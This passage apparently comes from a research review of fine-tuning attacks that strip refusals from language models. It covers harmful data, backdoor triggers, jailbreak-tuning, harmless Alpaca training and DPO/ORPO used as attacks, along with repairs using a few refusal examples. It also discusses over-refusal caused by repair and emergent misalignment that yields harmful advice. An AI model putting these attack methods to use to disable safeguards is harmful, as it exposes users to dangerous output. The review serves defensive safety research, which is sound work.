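In some runs, Zhang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples into training data for a customer's legitimate task, such as writing database queries, solving school mathematics problems or summarizing chats. The repair never lowered the task score by more than 0.2 points. In the one mathematics answer they print, the repaired model's text matches the unrepaired model's word for word. Adding more refusal examples barely lowered the attack success rate but noticeably lowered the task score.

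### Which refusals work

How well the repair works depends partly on which refusal is used. Zhang and colleagues started with a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose ASR was 95.2%, and repaired it with a single refusal at a time, testing one from each of the 11 categories and three general ones. The general refusals left an ASR of 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. A refusal about counterfeiting left 0.6%, one about hate speech 12.4%, one about personal financial advice 15.2%, and one about malware 16.4%, which is still a reduction of more than four fifths.

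They conclude that general refusals work better than specific ones. The evidence is thin, because they tried only one refusal per category and so cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of the wording. The "general" request that worked best, about bypassing security checks, is also close in subject to malware.

The form of the request may matter as much. If the examples printed in the appendix are the ones tested, six of the 14 requests begin with "How", including all three general ones, and none of those six left an ASR above 3.3%. The other eight left an average ASR of 9.4%. Most of them are commands to write or produce something, including the malware request, which is a command to write code. Fourteen examples are too few to settle the question, but anyone choosing a repair example could easily test it by rewording one request several ways.

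Zhang and colleagues also picked examples from three public safety datasets. In the one from Anthropic's dataset, the user asks to hear something bad, and the reply is "I don't understand what you're asking for." That is hardly a refusal, yet it brought the ASR to 0.0% on both Llama models and on GPT-4.1, and to 19.6% on Mistral. In another pair, as printed, the reply to a question about security checks declines to help someone get away with a crime. With that pair, the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.9%.

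Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that a refusal's meaning matters and its wording does not. But a reply that only professes confusion does not express a refusal. It may be enough to train the model to begin its answer with something unhelpful when a request sounds harmful. The zeros may also include confused replies, because a judge that checks for harmful content will pass them as readily as clear refusals.

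### Triggers and jailbreak-tuning

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of SFT repair on a jailbreak-tuned model. Halloran made six such models but did not test repair on any. The closest evidence comes from a test of trigger poisoning (a backdoor), in which an attacker trains the model to answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a chosen phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

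Zhang and colleagues poisoned their three open models in this way and repaired them with the usual refusal example, which did not contain the trigger. With the trigger in the prompt, Llama's ASR fell from 92.7% to 0.0%, Mistral's from 82.4% to 18.2% and Qwen's from 92.7% to 10.6%. The test was easier for Mistral and Qwen because, before the repair, they also complied with 45.5% and 58.2% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Much of their damage was therefore general, and an ordinary refusal example could easily repair it. Before its repair, Llama complied with 92.7% of harmful requests with the trigger but only 12.4% without it, so its result is better evidence that a refusal example without the trigger can disable the trigger.

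Other backdoors are harder to remove. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) retrained poisoned models on 300 clean examples and tested them on AdvBench requests, with an OpenAI safeguard model as the judge. Retraining reduced the attack success rate of an ordinary trigger from 95.2% to 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.0% to 1.4% on Qwen3.5-9B, but some other backdoors still succeeded 92% to 98% of the time. More than doubling the number of training passes reduced one of those to 4.3%, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by about nine points. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes earlier findings on whether backdoors survive safety training as inconclusive.

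Trigger poisoning uses an arbitrary phrase that has no effect on the released model, whereas jailbreak-tuning uses a prompt that already pushes that model towards compliance. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that stronger jailbreak prompts also make fine-tuning attacks stronger. If a repair returned the model exactly to its released state, the trigger would be harmless, but the jailbreak prompt would work as well as it did before the attack.

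A backdoor is meant to leave ordinary refusals intact so that nobody notices it. But Halloran's jailbreak-tuned models refused only 22% to 51% of plain StrongREJECT requests, even though every harmful example in their training came with a jailbreak prompt. In that respect they resemble the models that one refusal repaired. A reasonable guess is that a few refusals would restore most of a jailbreak-tuned model's refusals of plain requests, but that it would still comply more often when the user adds the jailbreak prompt. Halloran's six models would be enough to test this.

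### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their result through gradients. The gradient of the loss on a training example gives, for every weight, the direction and relative size of the change that would lower the loss fastest (once its sign is flipped). For one weight matrix the gradient is itself a matrix G, and singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns of decreasing strength:

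G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The cumulative energy ratio is the share of the gradient's total squared strength in its k strongest patterns:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For example, if the strengths were 3, 1, 1 and 1, CER(1) would be 9/12, or 0.75. CER(20) is 0.92 for refusals on Llama-3.1-8B, although many of the model's matrices can hold 4,096 patterns. Zhang and colleagues call such a gradient low-rank.

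They then measured how much the gradient of a single refusal overlaps with the average gradient over the whole set of refusals, on a scale where 1 means that one set of directions lies entirely inside the other. For the security-checks example, the overlap was 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.94 on Qwen. If different refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions, ten updates on one refusal will do about as much as ten updates on many.

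Some of this would be true of any short text, however. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each token,

G = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ

where xₜ is the layer's input at token t and δₜ is the error that training passes back to the layer's output there. Each term contributes a single pattern, so a text of 50 tokens cannot produce more than 50 patterns, whether it is a refusal or a recipe for soup. Zhang and colleagues call the ratios for refusals the highest, but their table has no figures for harmless or harmful text of the same length.

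The overlap scores have a similar weakness. An average over 256 refusals contains thousands of these terms and can spread over nearly every direction in a layer. If it does, almost any gradient would overlap with it. Counting only the strongest directions would avoid the problem, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention a cutoff. The same scores for a harmless sentence would be a useful comparison.

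*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) suggests another reason why so little training might be enough. The study fine-tuned three code-writing models on harmful data, then trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the models' internal activity. In the late layers, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, about as well as before the harmful training. The damaged models still represented which requests were harmful but no longer acted on that information. A repair would then only have to reconnect that information to refusal. Glass and colleagues interpret recovery after a weight edit the same way.

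The results in *Safety at One Shot* fit this explanation well. Across the attacks, ASR after repair was 0.0% to 0.3% for Llama, 9% to 12% for Qwen and 15% to 23% for Mistral, in each case a little below that of the released model. We would expect each model to return to about its old level if the example switches an old mechanism back on, but not if it teaches refusal from nothing. Harmless fine-tuning also seems to leave the mechanism in place, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten refusals repaired the damage from it.

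The two explanations are compatible, because reconnecting an existing mechanism may well take a change in only a few directions. But only the second explains the differences between models.

### The convergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of training steps a repair needs does not have to grow with the size of the model. Let L be the loss on the safety data, L* its lowest possible value and η the step size. They assume that near each point on the training path, some matrix H bounds the curvature of L (its matrix of second derivatives) from above. The largest eigenvalue of H is at most ℓ. Its effective rank, meaning the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most r. They also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, for some μ > 0,

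½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

which rules out flat regions where training could stall far above the minimum. If η is at most 1/(ℓr), every step then satisfies

L(θₜ₊₁) − L* ≤ (1 − μη)(L(θₜ) − L*)

Each step shrinks the remaining gap between the loss and L* by at least a fixed proportion. Bringing the gap below ε takes on the order of r(ℓ/μ) log((L(θ₀) − L*)/ε) steps, where θ₀ now stands for the weights at the start of the repair. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

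Their experiments are consistent with this. Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes, as did 7-billion-parameter models damaged with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

But the theorem does not explain why ten steps are enough. Under these assumptions μ cannot exceed ℓ, so the guaranteed reduction per step is at most 1/r. If r is about 20, the number of directions that Zhang and colleagues consider sufficient for a repair, the theorem guarantees at best that ten steps shrink the gap to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original size. The actual repairs were much faster. The curvature assumption also has only indirect support, because Zhang and colleagues measured gradients, not second derivatives.

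A more basic limit is that L covers only the training data, here one question and one reply. A model could minimize L by memorizing that reply and still answer every other harmful request. The experiments show that the refusal generalizes, but the theorem does not address generalization.

### How complete is the recovery?

A model that refused everything would also score 0.0% on HEx-PHI. Zhang and colleagues rule this out with their task scores and with general tests, where scores barely moved. For instance, the MMLU score of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned for database queries went from 86.40 to 86.38. But over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous, and database queries, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions rarely do, so these tests could miss it.

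*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues in the training requests that a model learns to associate with refusing. In the repair example, "bypass" and "security" are obvious candidates. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this, which would mean asking the repaired model a few hundred harmless questions about bypassing security, such as how to get past a forgotten password on one's own laptop.

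Zhang and colleagues observed over-refusal in an appendix experiment with a different form of repair. They took only the strongest patterns of the refusal gradient, multiplied them by a coefficient α, and added them directly to the weights. (The main text gives 20 patterns as sufficient, the appendix 50.) With α below 0.8, many harmful answers remained. The repair worked between 1.0 and 1.2, but above 1.2 the model refused so many harmless requests that its task score fell rapidly. A correction about 20% too strong was therefore enough to cause over-refusal. SFT on one example may have a wider margin, but nobody has measured it.

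The repaired model also seems to pick up the example's wording. When asked about a pipe bomb, the released Llama-3.1-8B declines and explains that such devices are illegal and dangerous. The repaired model gives no explanation. It declines in one short sentence and then tells the user to follow safety guidelines, almost exactly as the training reply does. It still adapts the refusal to the request, so it has learned more than a fixed string.

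Zhang and colleagues tested some attackers who prepare for the repair. One included the repair question itself in the harmful training data, with a harmful answer. Others trained the model to open with a refusal before helping, or to follow the harmful answer with a misleading ending. Llama returned to 0.0% every time. Mistral ended at 16.4%, 19.2% and 22.8%, the last just below its released level of 23.6%. None of these attackers could train the model again after the repair. The paper's conclusion leaves defenses against adaptive adversaries to future research.

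### Would a second attack be as easy?

If the low-rank explanation is right, a second attack should be easy. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the main directions of the refusal gradient are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. They don't report the angle, but if this is right, harmful training uses the same few directions with the sign reversed. One harmful example should then have the effect of many, just as one refusal example does. The convergence theorem also applies to harmful training, because its proof doesn't depend on the training reply being a refusal.

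Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse, reliably removing refusals from safety-aligned models by reinforcement learning on a single prompt. The models largely kept their usefulness. The abstract concerns aligned models in general, so it does not show whether a repaired model is easier or harder to break than one that was never attacked.

The repaired model may be easier to unalign than the released one was. The customer's task skills came through the repair almost unchanged, so ten small updates evidently leave most of the earlier training in place, and the model may also retain what it learned from the harmful answers. Ten passes over a single example is also overfitting by most definitions, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a little harmless training undid the safety of models that had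 overfitted to refusing. On the other hand, the repair may reactivate the original refusal mechanism, which would make the repaired model about as robust as the released one. Even then it would not be very robust, since 100 harmful examples had raised the released models' ASR to at least 95%.

A fine-tuning provider can live with this, because it can repeat the repair after every job for about a minute of GPU time.

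## Models broken by harmless training and repaired with ten examples

A provider would have reason to run that repair after every job even if none of its customers meant harm. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. ASR on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4o mini, rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. A hundred examples from Dolly, a similar collection, raised ASR by about as much in both models.

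Earlier researchers had traced such damage to a minority of examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful data, which would let a provider filter them out. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by one measure of this similarity and trained the released Llama on the 100 that scored lowest. Filtering reduced the damage, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Its ASR was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%.

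Ten refusal examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After a much longer fine-tuning run on 5,000 Alpaca examples, fifty refusal examples were enough. If the repair settings in the appendix apply throughout, the ten-example repair would take ten small updates, as many as Zhang and colleagues used in *Safety at One Shot*. The fifty-example repair would take 35 updates, at a fifth of the learning rate used for the 1,250 updates before the repair.

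When fine-tuning updated every weight, the repair restored refusals but little of the general ability that had been lost. The 5,000-example run lowered the released Llama's MMLU score from 68.6 to 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A version of Llama with 256 extra safety examples fell from 66.5 to 30.6, and the repair raised it only to 32.7. Guo and colleagues describe their repairs as largely preserving general ability, which is true relative to the broken model, but no provider would want to serve a model that scores this low. With LoRA, the same version scored 64.5 after the 5,000 examples and 65.6 after the repair.

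Guo and colleagues did not test the repaired models for over-refusal. They report the repaired models' other scores only for versions with extra safety training, and do not say whether the repair examples came from that training set. If the examples did come from it, the models had already been trained on them, which may make refusals easier to restore than with unfamiliar examples.

### Overridden or erased?

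Guo and colleagues argue that their broken models, like the code-writing models in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They say harmless training disrupts the "routing", the late computation that turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

Their simplest evidence comes from a test without further training, in which they started the broken model's answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and let the model continue. This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another version with about 10,000. A fixed phrase can't teach a model what is harmful, so they conclude that the model's knowledge of harm must have survived.

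An older result weakens this argument. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made base models, which have had no safety training, begin their answers with refusal phrases. Llama-2-7B's share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn that from ordinary pretraining. A forced opening can therefore make a model look safe even if none of its safety training has survived.

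Qi and colleagues argued from this result that safety training is shallow, meaning it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers and found the largest differences at the start. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the opening tokens had the largest gradients and their probabilities shifted most. The model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

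Shallow alignment may also explain why harmless data weakens refusals. Most Alpaca answers go straight to the content, so training on them makes a model more likely to do the same. If the model's refusals depend on the first few words of its response, it then has little else to make it refuse.

Guo and colleagues looked for a surviving refusal signal with the logit lens, a method for reading a model's unfinished computation. Normally, only the state after the last layer passes through the output matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies that matrix to the state h_ℓ after each layer ℓ:

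z_ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

They took these scores at the position where the model is about to write its first token. From the highest score in a set R of refusing tokens, they subtracted the highest score in a set C of complying ones:

m_ℓ = max_{t∈R} z_ℓ(t) − max_{t∈C} z_ℓ(t)

This margin is positive when the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. In the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score rises through the late layers and ends above the compliance score. After training on the hundred Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rises, but the compliance score starts rising earlier and ends higher. This is better evidence than the forced opening, because this test doesn't push the model towards refusing.

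To find out which layers cause the change, they ran the intact and the broken model on the same harmful prompt and copied the intact model's state after one layer into the broken model. They scored each such patch by the share of the lost margin that it restored:

Effect(ℓ) = (m_patched − m_broken) / (m_intact − m_broken)

A patch from the intact model into the broken one at the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse patch made the intact model's margin negative.

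The 96.9% is weak evidence of where the damage lies, because copying the intact model's final state reproduces its output almost exactly wherever the damage is. Only the normalization and the output matrix come after the final layer, and training on a hundred examples will hardly have changed those. The comparison with earlier layers is more informative. The effect grew with depth and became dominant at the final layer, which suggests that much of the damage occurs late.

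### A larger test of the same idea

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Cao, Lyu and colleagues, supports the main claim on many more models but places the damage earlier in the network. They trained probes on eight released chat models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. This tests whether information about harmfulness keeps the same form after fine-tuning, whereas newly trained probes would show only that it is still somewhere in the model.

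At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But at the last token before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the 84 models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 87% in the others. The models' representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and had moved furthest for the requests that a model went on to answer.

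So the models still represented the harm in the request, and the change appeared just before they answered. But in five of the eight models it was already visible halfway through the network, so the final layers can't fully account for it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. On requests from sources the probes had not seen, the separation at the request also shrank somewhat, to 84% in the models with weakened refusals.

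### Sharpness in the last layer

Guo and colleagues also looked for the damage in the weights, using a measure called Fisher sharpness. In plain words, it is how strongly the probability of a refusal reacts to a small change in a group of weights, in whichever direction has the greatest effect. For each of N harmful requests, let gᵢ be the gradient of the refusal's log-probability with respect to those weights. The Fisher matrix is

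F = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. In one matrix of the last layer, the sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold after the hundred Alpaca examples. The same measurement for correct answers to science questions, in a model trained on such questions, rose only about 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training makes the last step towards refusal fragile while mostly sparing knowledge. (The sparing was relative. Llama's accuracy on those questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%.)

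But the rise in sharpness may partly be a symptom of the lost refusals. The gradient is small while a model gives the refusal a high probability and grows as that probability falls. For a single token with probability p, the error that training sends back from the output is at least 1 − p. If p drops from 0.99 to 0.20, this minimum rises from 0.01 to 0.80, and its square, which the Fisher matrix depends on, rises 6,400-fold. Almost any training that stopped a model from refusing would therefore tend to raise the sharpness. This effect wouldn't obviously explain why the sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the concentration in the last layers is still some evidence about location.

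A better test of the theory is to avoid sharpness during training and see whether the refusals survive. Guo and colleagues did this with ASAM, an optimizer that favors flatter regions. After training on a hundred examples, ASAM reduced the released Qwen's ASR from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama's only from 75.4% to 63.3%. Sharpness probably contributes to the damage, but it apparently isn't the main cause in Llama.

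### Extra safety training before the harmless data

Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune any repaired model again, so they did not measure how long a repair lasts. Their closest test of durability used models that had never lost their refusals and that they had reinforced with 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples. Each of these models started with an ASR of 0% on HEx-PHI. The table shows their ASR after training on a hundred harmless examples, alongside that of the released models.

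| Model and harmless data | Released | With 256 extra | With 10,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

In every row, the model trained on the 256 extra examples started out safer than the released one but ended up less safe. The 10,000 examples helped in three of the four rows, by 2 to 16 points. Each figure averages only two runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Preference training did no better. A Llama model aligned with DPO went from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on a hundred Alpaca examples.

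The damage looks smaller on StrongREJECT, where Guo and colleagues report the share of requests for which the model gave no harmful answer. The released Llama scored 44.8%. Training on 10,000 extra examples raised the score to 90.5%, and then training on the hundred Alpaca examples lowered it to 47.0%. By this measure, the harmless training erased nearly all of the gain from the extra examples but did not leave the model less safe than the released version. However, Halloran found that the same released model refused 98.4% of StrongREJECT requests, so the two studies presumably used quite different prompts or scoring rules.

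LoRA did much less damage in a short run. After a hundred Alpaca examples, the ASR was 2.4% for the released Llama, 24.5% for the version with 256 extra safety examples and 11.0% for the version with 10,000. After 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8%, 58.8% and 31.2%. Cao and colleagues also used LoRA, with 1,600 examples from three instruction datasets, and their Llama-3.1-8B models then complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests. A provider that offers only LoRA therefore still has to check its customers' models.

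Another experiment suggests that safety added late is especially easy to lose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to fine-tune Llama 3 8B towards safer answers. LoRA training on harmless conversations then raised the harm scores of two such models from 0.09 to 0.83 and from 0.08 to 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's safety training, scored only 0.12 after the same LoRA training. The test had 40 prompts, and the added safety did not come from SFT on refusals. But the gap is large, and a ten-example repair is also a small late addition, so it may be easy to lose too.

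Customers may also fine-tune a model several times. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. When trained on only these tasks, both models ended with a higher attack success rate than they started with, and much of the variation between orders depended on which task came last. A provider that tests a model after the first fine-tuning job therefore can't assume that the result will hold after the third.

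They then tried to keep the refusals in place by mixing 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 were refusals and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. Mistral's ASR on HarmBench ended an average of 51.1 points below its starting level, but its refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful rose by 53.4 points. In a gentler version, they trained the model to reproduce the original model's token scores on the same 500 examples. This lowered the ASR by 5.4 points and raised the refusal rate on those harmless requests by 5.1 points.

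The over-refusal figure matters for anyone who plans to repeat a small repair after every job. Each repair trains the model on refusals again, and if over-refusal accumulates, a long-standing customer's model could become useless for legitimate questions on topics such as computer security. The effect may be much weaker with Guo and colleagues' repair, which needs far fewer refusals per job than Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, but nobody has measured it.

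### Why harmless data both breaks and restores refusals

Training on ordinary instruction data removed refusals from Guo and colleagues' models, but when Halloran used the same kind of data, OpenHermes, to repair six weight-edited models, all six refused more often. The table compares training runs that updated every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, with learning rates given as multiples of the one Glass and colleagues used.

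| Training run | Starting model | Learning rate | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 100 Alpaca examples | Released | 5 | 25 | ASR 6.2% → 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, 5,000 Alpaca examples | Released | 5 | 1,250 | ASR 6.2% → 71.2% |
| Cao and colleagues, three instruction datasets | Released | 2 | 200 | Compliance 0.7% → 54–84% |
| Glass and colleagues, OpenOrca | Released | 1 | 1,024 | Refusals 96% → 99% |
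| Glass and colleagues, OpenOrca | Weight-edited | 1 | 1,024 | Refusals 1% → 51% |

The last two rows are evidence against the idea that general training pulls every model towards a middling refusal rate, because the intact Llama kept its refusals. A model's starting point affects how much it can gain, but doesn't explain why Guo and colleagues' models broke.

The amount of training doesn't explain it either. Guo and colleagues' longer run and the OpenOrca run had a similar number of updates, with opposite results. (The Alpaca run passed over the same 5,000 examples five times, whereas the OpenOrca run used 262,144 different ones, and nobody has tested whether the repetition matters.)

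A high learning rate makes training more disruptive, and Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing after Guo and colleagues' training, which suggests that the training was harsh. Halloran's repair was much gentler. It used the same learning rate as the OpenOrca run, apparently with a form of LoRA. Guo's and Cao's teams both used a rate twenty times higher with LoRA. But the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues' Llama models still lost most of their refusals at only twice the rate of the OpenOrca run, with a fifth as many updates. None of these studies varied the learning rate on its own.

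That leaves the data, which Cao and colleagues tested in part by holding the LoRA settings fixed and changing only the dataset. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on seven chat models, while training on school mathematics or medical questions mostly left them intact. For example, Llama answered a request for help robbing a bank after Alpaca training, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems.

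In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary instruction data did only modest damage. They argue that harmless examples do the most damage when they train a model to answer prompts it would have refused. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning made one model refuse more often. Its refusals of harmful prompts rose to 100%, and its over-refusal on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, rose from 2.8 to 15.6.

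The most likely explanation for the contrast with Glass and colleagues is the small number of refusals in their data. Refusals made up 0.1% of the examples, so one appeared about once every four updates. A random sample of a hundred examples from the same collection would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Guo and colleagues showed that ten refusals can undo the damage from a hundred harmless examples, and that fifty can undo the damage from 5,000. Occasional refusals throughout training could therefore repair an intact model as fast as the rest of the data weakens it. A weight-edited model already refuses rarely, so the same refusals would raise its refusal rate.

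Halloran's result fits this account less comfortably, because teknium had filtered refusals out of OpenHermes, though some may have slipped through.

The type of damage may matter as well. A weight edit blocks one direction that the model uses for refusing, without training it to comply. Alpaca training leaves that direction available but strengthens the tendency to answer. A weak push towards refusal may be enough in an edited model because the tendency to answer is weaker there. An experiment could test this by taking a weight-edited Llama and an Alpaca-broken Llama that refuse equally often, and training separate copies of each on OpenOrca with and without its refusals.

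### Does emergent misalignment explain it?

OpenAI researchers had already found that a little harmless data can restore good behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then behaved badly in unrelated areas, for instance by giving harmful advice. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad habit emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning the model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, reduced the score to 0.5%.

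The score measures bad behavior in answers to ordinary questions and does not count refusals of harmful requests, so the result is not evidence that harmless data restores refusals. The repair data also directly opposed the damage by replacing incorrect answers with correct ones, while Alpaca has no such relation to refusing. The researchers limit their claim to this type of misalignment. They also found that five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written data made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned.

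The proposed mechanism is closer to the refusal results. The researchers found internal features associated with characters, such as a "toxic persona", which became more active after the bad training. Strengthening or weakening these features changed how misaligned the model was. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same in four open models, where adjusting single features made misaligned models behave almost normally again. In those models, as in the ones that lost their refusals after training on Alpaca, fine-tuning seems to have changed the balance between tendencies the models already had.

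This theory doesn't yet explain why Halloran's repair restores refusals while training on Alpaca removes them, since both use a helpful assistant's answers. Good instruction data might strengthen a helpful-assistant character that refuses harmful requests, but the theory would also need to predict which helpful answers strengthen its refusals and which weaken them.

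## Five rounds of attack and repair on one model

A provider that repairs a customer's model after every fine-tuning job may have to undo new harmful training many times. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this with five rounds of attack and repair on Llama-3.1-8B. (A different team wrote *Safety at One Shot*.) They also compared six training methods over a single round, first as attacks and then as repairs.

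### Models, methods and judges

Zhang and colleagues attacked four open chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GLM-4-9B and Gemma-2-9B. They repaired only Llama and Gemma. The attack dataset, MisQA, contains 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. A defender would not know what data the attacker had used, so the repairs used two public collections of paired answers, safe-rlhf (a sample of 950) and hh-rlhf (500).

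Four of the methods, LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, are forms of SFT that train only a small number of parameters. QLoRA is LoRA with the fixed weights stored at 4-bit precision to save memory. AdaLoRA gives larger matrices to the parts of the network that seem to matter most. IA3 learns factors that scale some of the model's internal signals up or down, instead of adding matrices.

The other two methods, DPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), learn from pairs of answers. They also train LoRA matrices, so LoRA, DPO and ORPO differ mainly in their loss. But the SFT methods ran at nearly seven times the learning rate of DPO and ORPO, so any difference in results may not come from the loss alone.

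The test set has 1,900 harmful questions from four public collections. Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini judged every answer, and Zhang and colleagues describe the verdict as a majority vote. In their appendix, however, they count an answer as unsafe only if "more than two" of the three judges agree, which would require all three and lower every score. The vote matched the human label on 84% of 200 answers that they labeled by hand, none of which came from a repaired model. Sampling error on 1,900 questions is only about two points either way, but the judges' mistakes could easily add more than that.

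### What the three losses reward

The SFT loss falls only when the wanted answer becomes more probable. DPO compares two answers to a prompt x, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π_θ(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the start of training, β is a scale factor, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In a repair, the frozen copy is the unaligned model.

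At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, for example, the loss falls to 0.31 when the difference in square brackets reaches 10. Training can produce that difference by making the preferred answer about 150 times more likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely, or by leaving the preferred answer alone and making the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has not learned what to write instead.

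ORPO has no frozen copy and adds an SFT term:

L_ORPO = L_SFT(y₊) − λ log σ(log OR)

OR = odds(y₊|x) / odds(y₋|x), where odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

The number λ sets the weight of the comparison. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. The odds are 0.25 and 1, so OR is 0.25 and the comparison adds 1.61λ to the loss. If the two probabilities are swapped, OR is 4 and the comparison adds only 0.22λ. The SFT term keeps raising the preferred answer's probability until that answer is itself likely, which DPO does not require.

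(The formula in the paper omits the logarithm before OR, which must be a slip. OR is never negative, so without the logarithm the comparison could never add more than 0.69λ, however strongly the model favored the wrong answer.)

An attacker can use the same losses by making the harmful answer the preferred one and the refusal the rejected one.

### How well each method attacks

The table shows the ASR in percent, which Zhang and colleagues call the unsafety score, before and after each attack.

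| Model | Released | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 74 | 68 | 76 | 52 | 41 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 53 | 78 | 76 | 73 | 56 | 60 | 77 |
| GLM-4-9B | 25 | 75 | 64 | 49 | 34 | 43 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 80 |

They call ORPO the most effective attack, with an average ASR of 75% against 59% for LoRA. The lead comes entirely from Gemma, where none of the four SFT methods raised ASR above 11%. On the other three models, LoRA averages 76% and ORPO 74%. SFT that updates every weight averages 78% on those three and reaches 51% on Gemma.

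The released Llama scored 35% here, far above the 1.5% it scored in *Safety at One Shot*. The test sets and judges differ, and this test set includes requests for legal, financial and health advice. If a repair returned Llama to its released state, the model would still score about 35% on this test set.

### Repair with safer answers

The next table shows the ASR of the attacked Llama models before and after repair with safe-rlhf. Zhang and colleagues report each repair as a change in ASR, so the repaired values are the attacked model's ASR plus that change and may be off by about a point.

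| Attack on Llama | Before repair | LoRA repair | DPO repair | ORPO repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74 | 43 | 74 | 42 |
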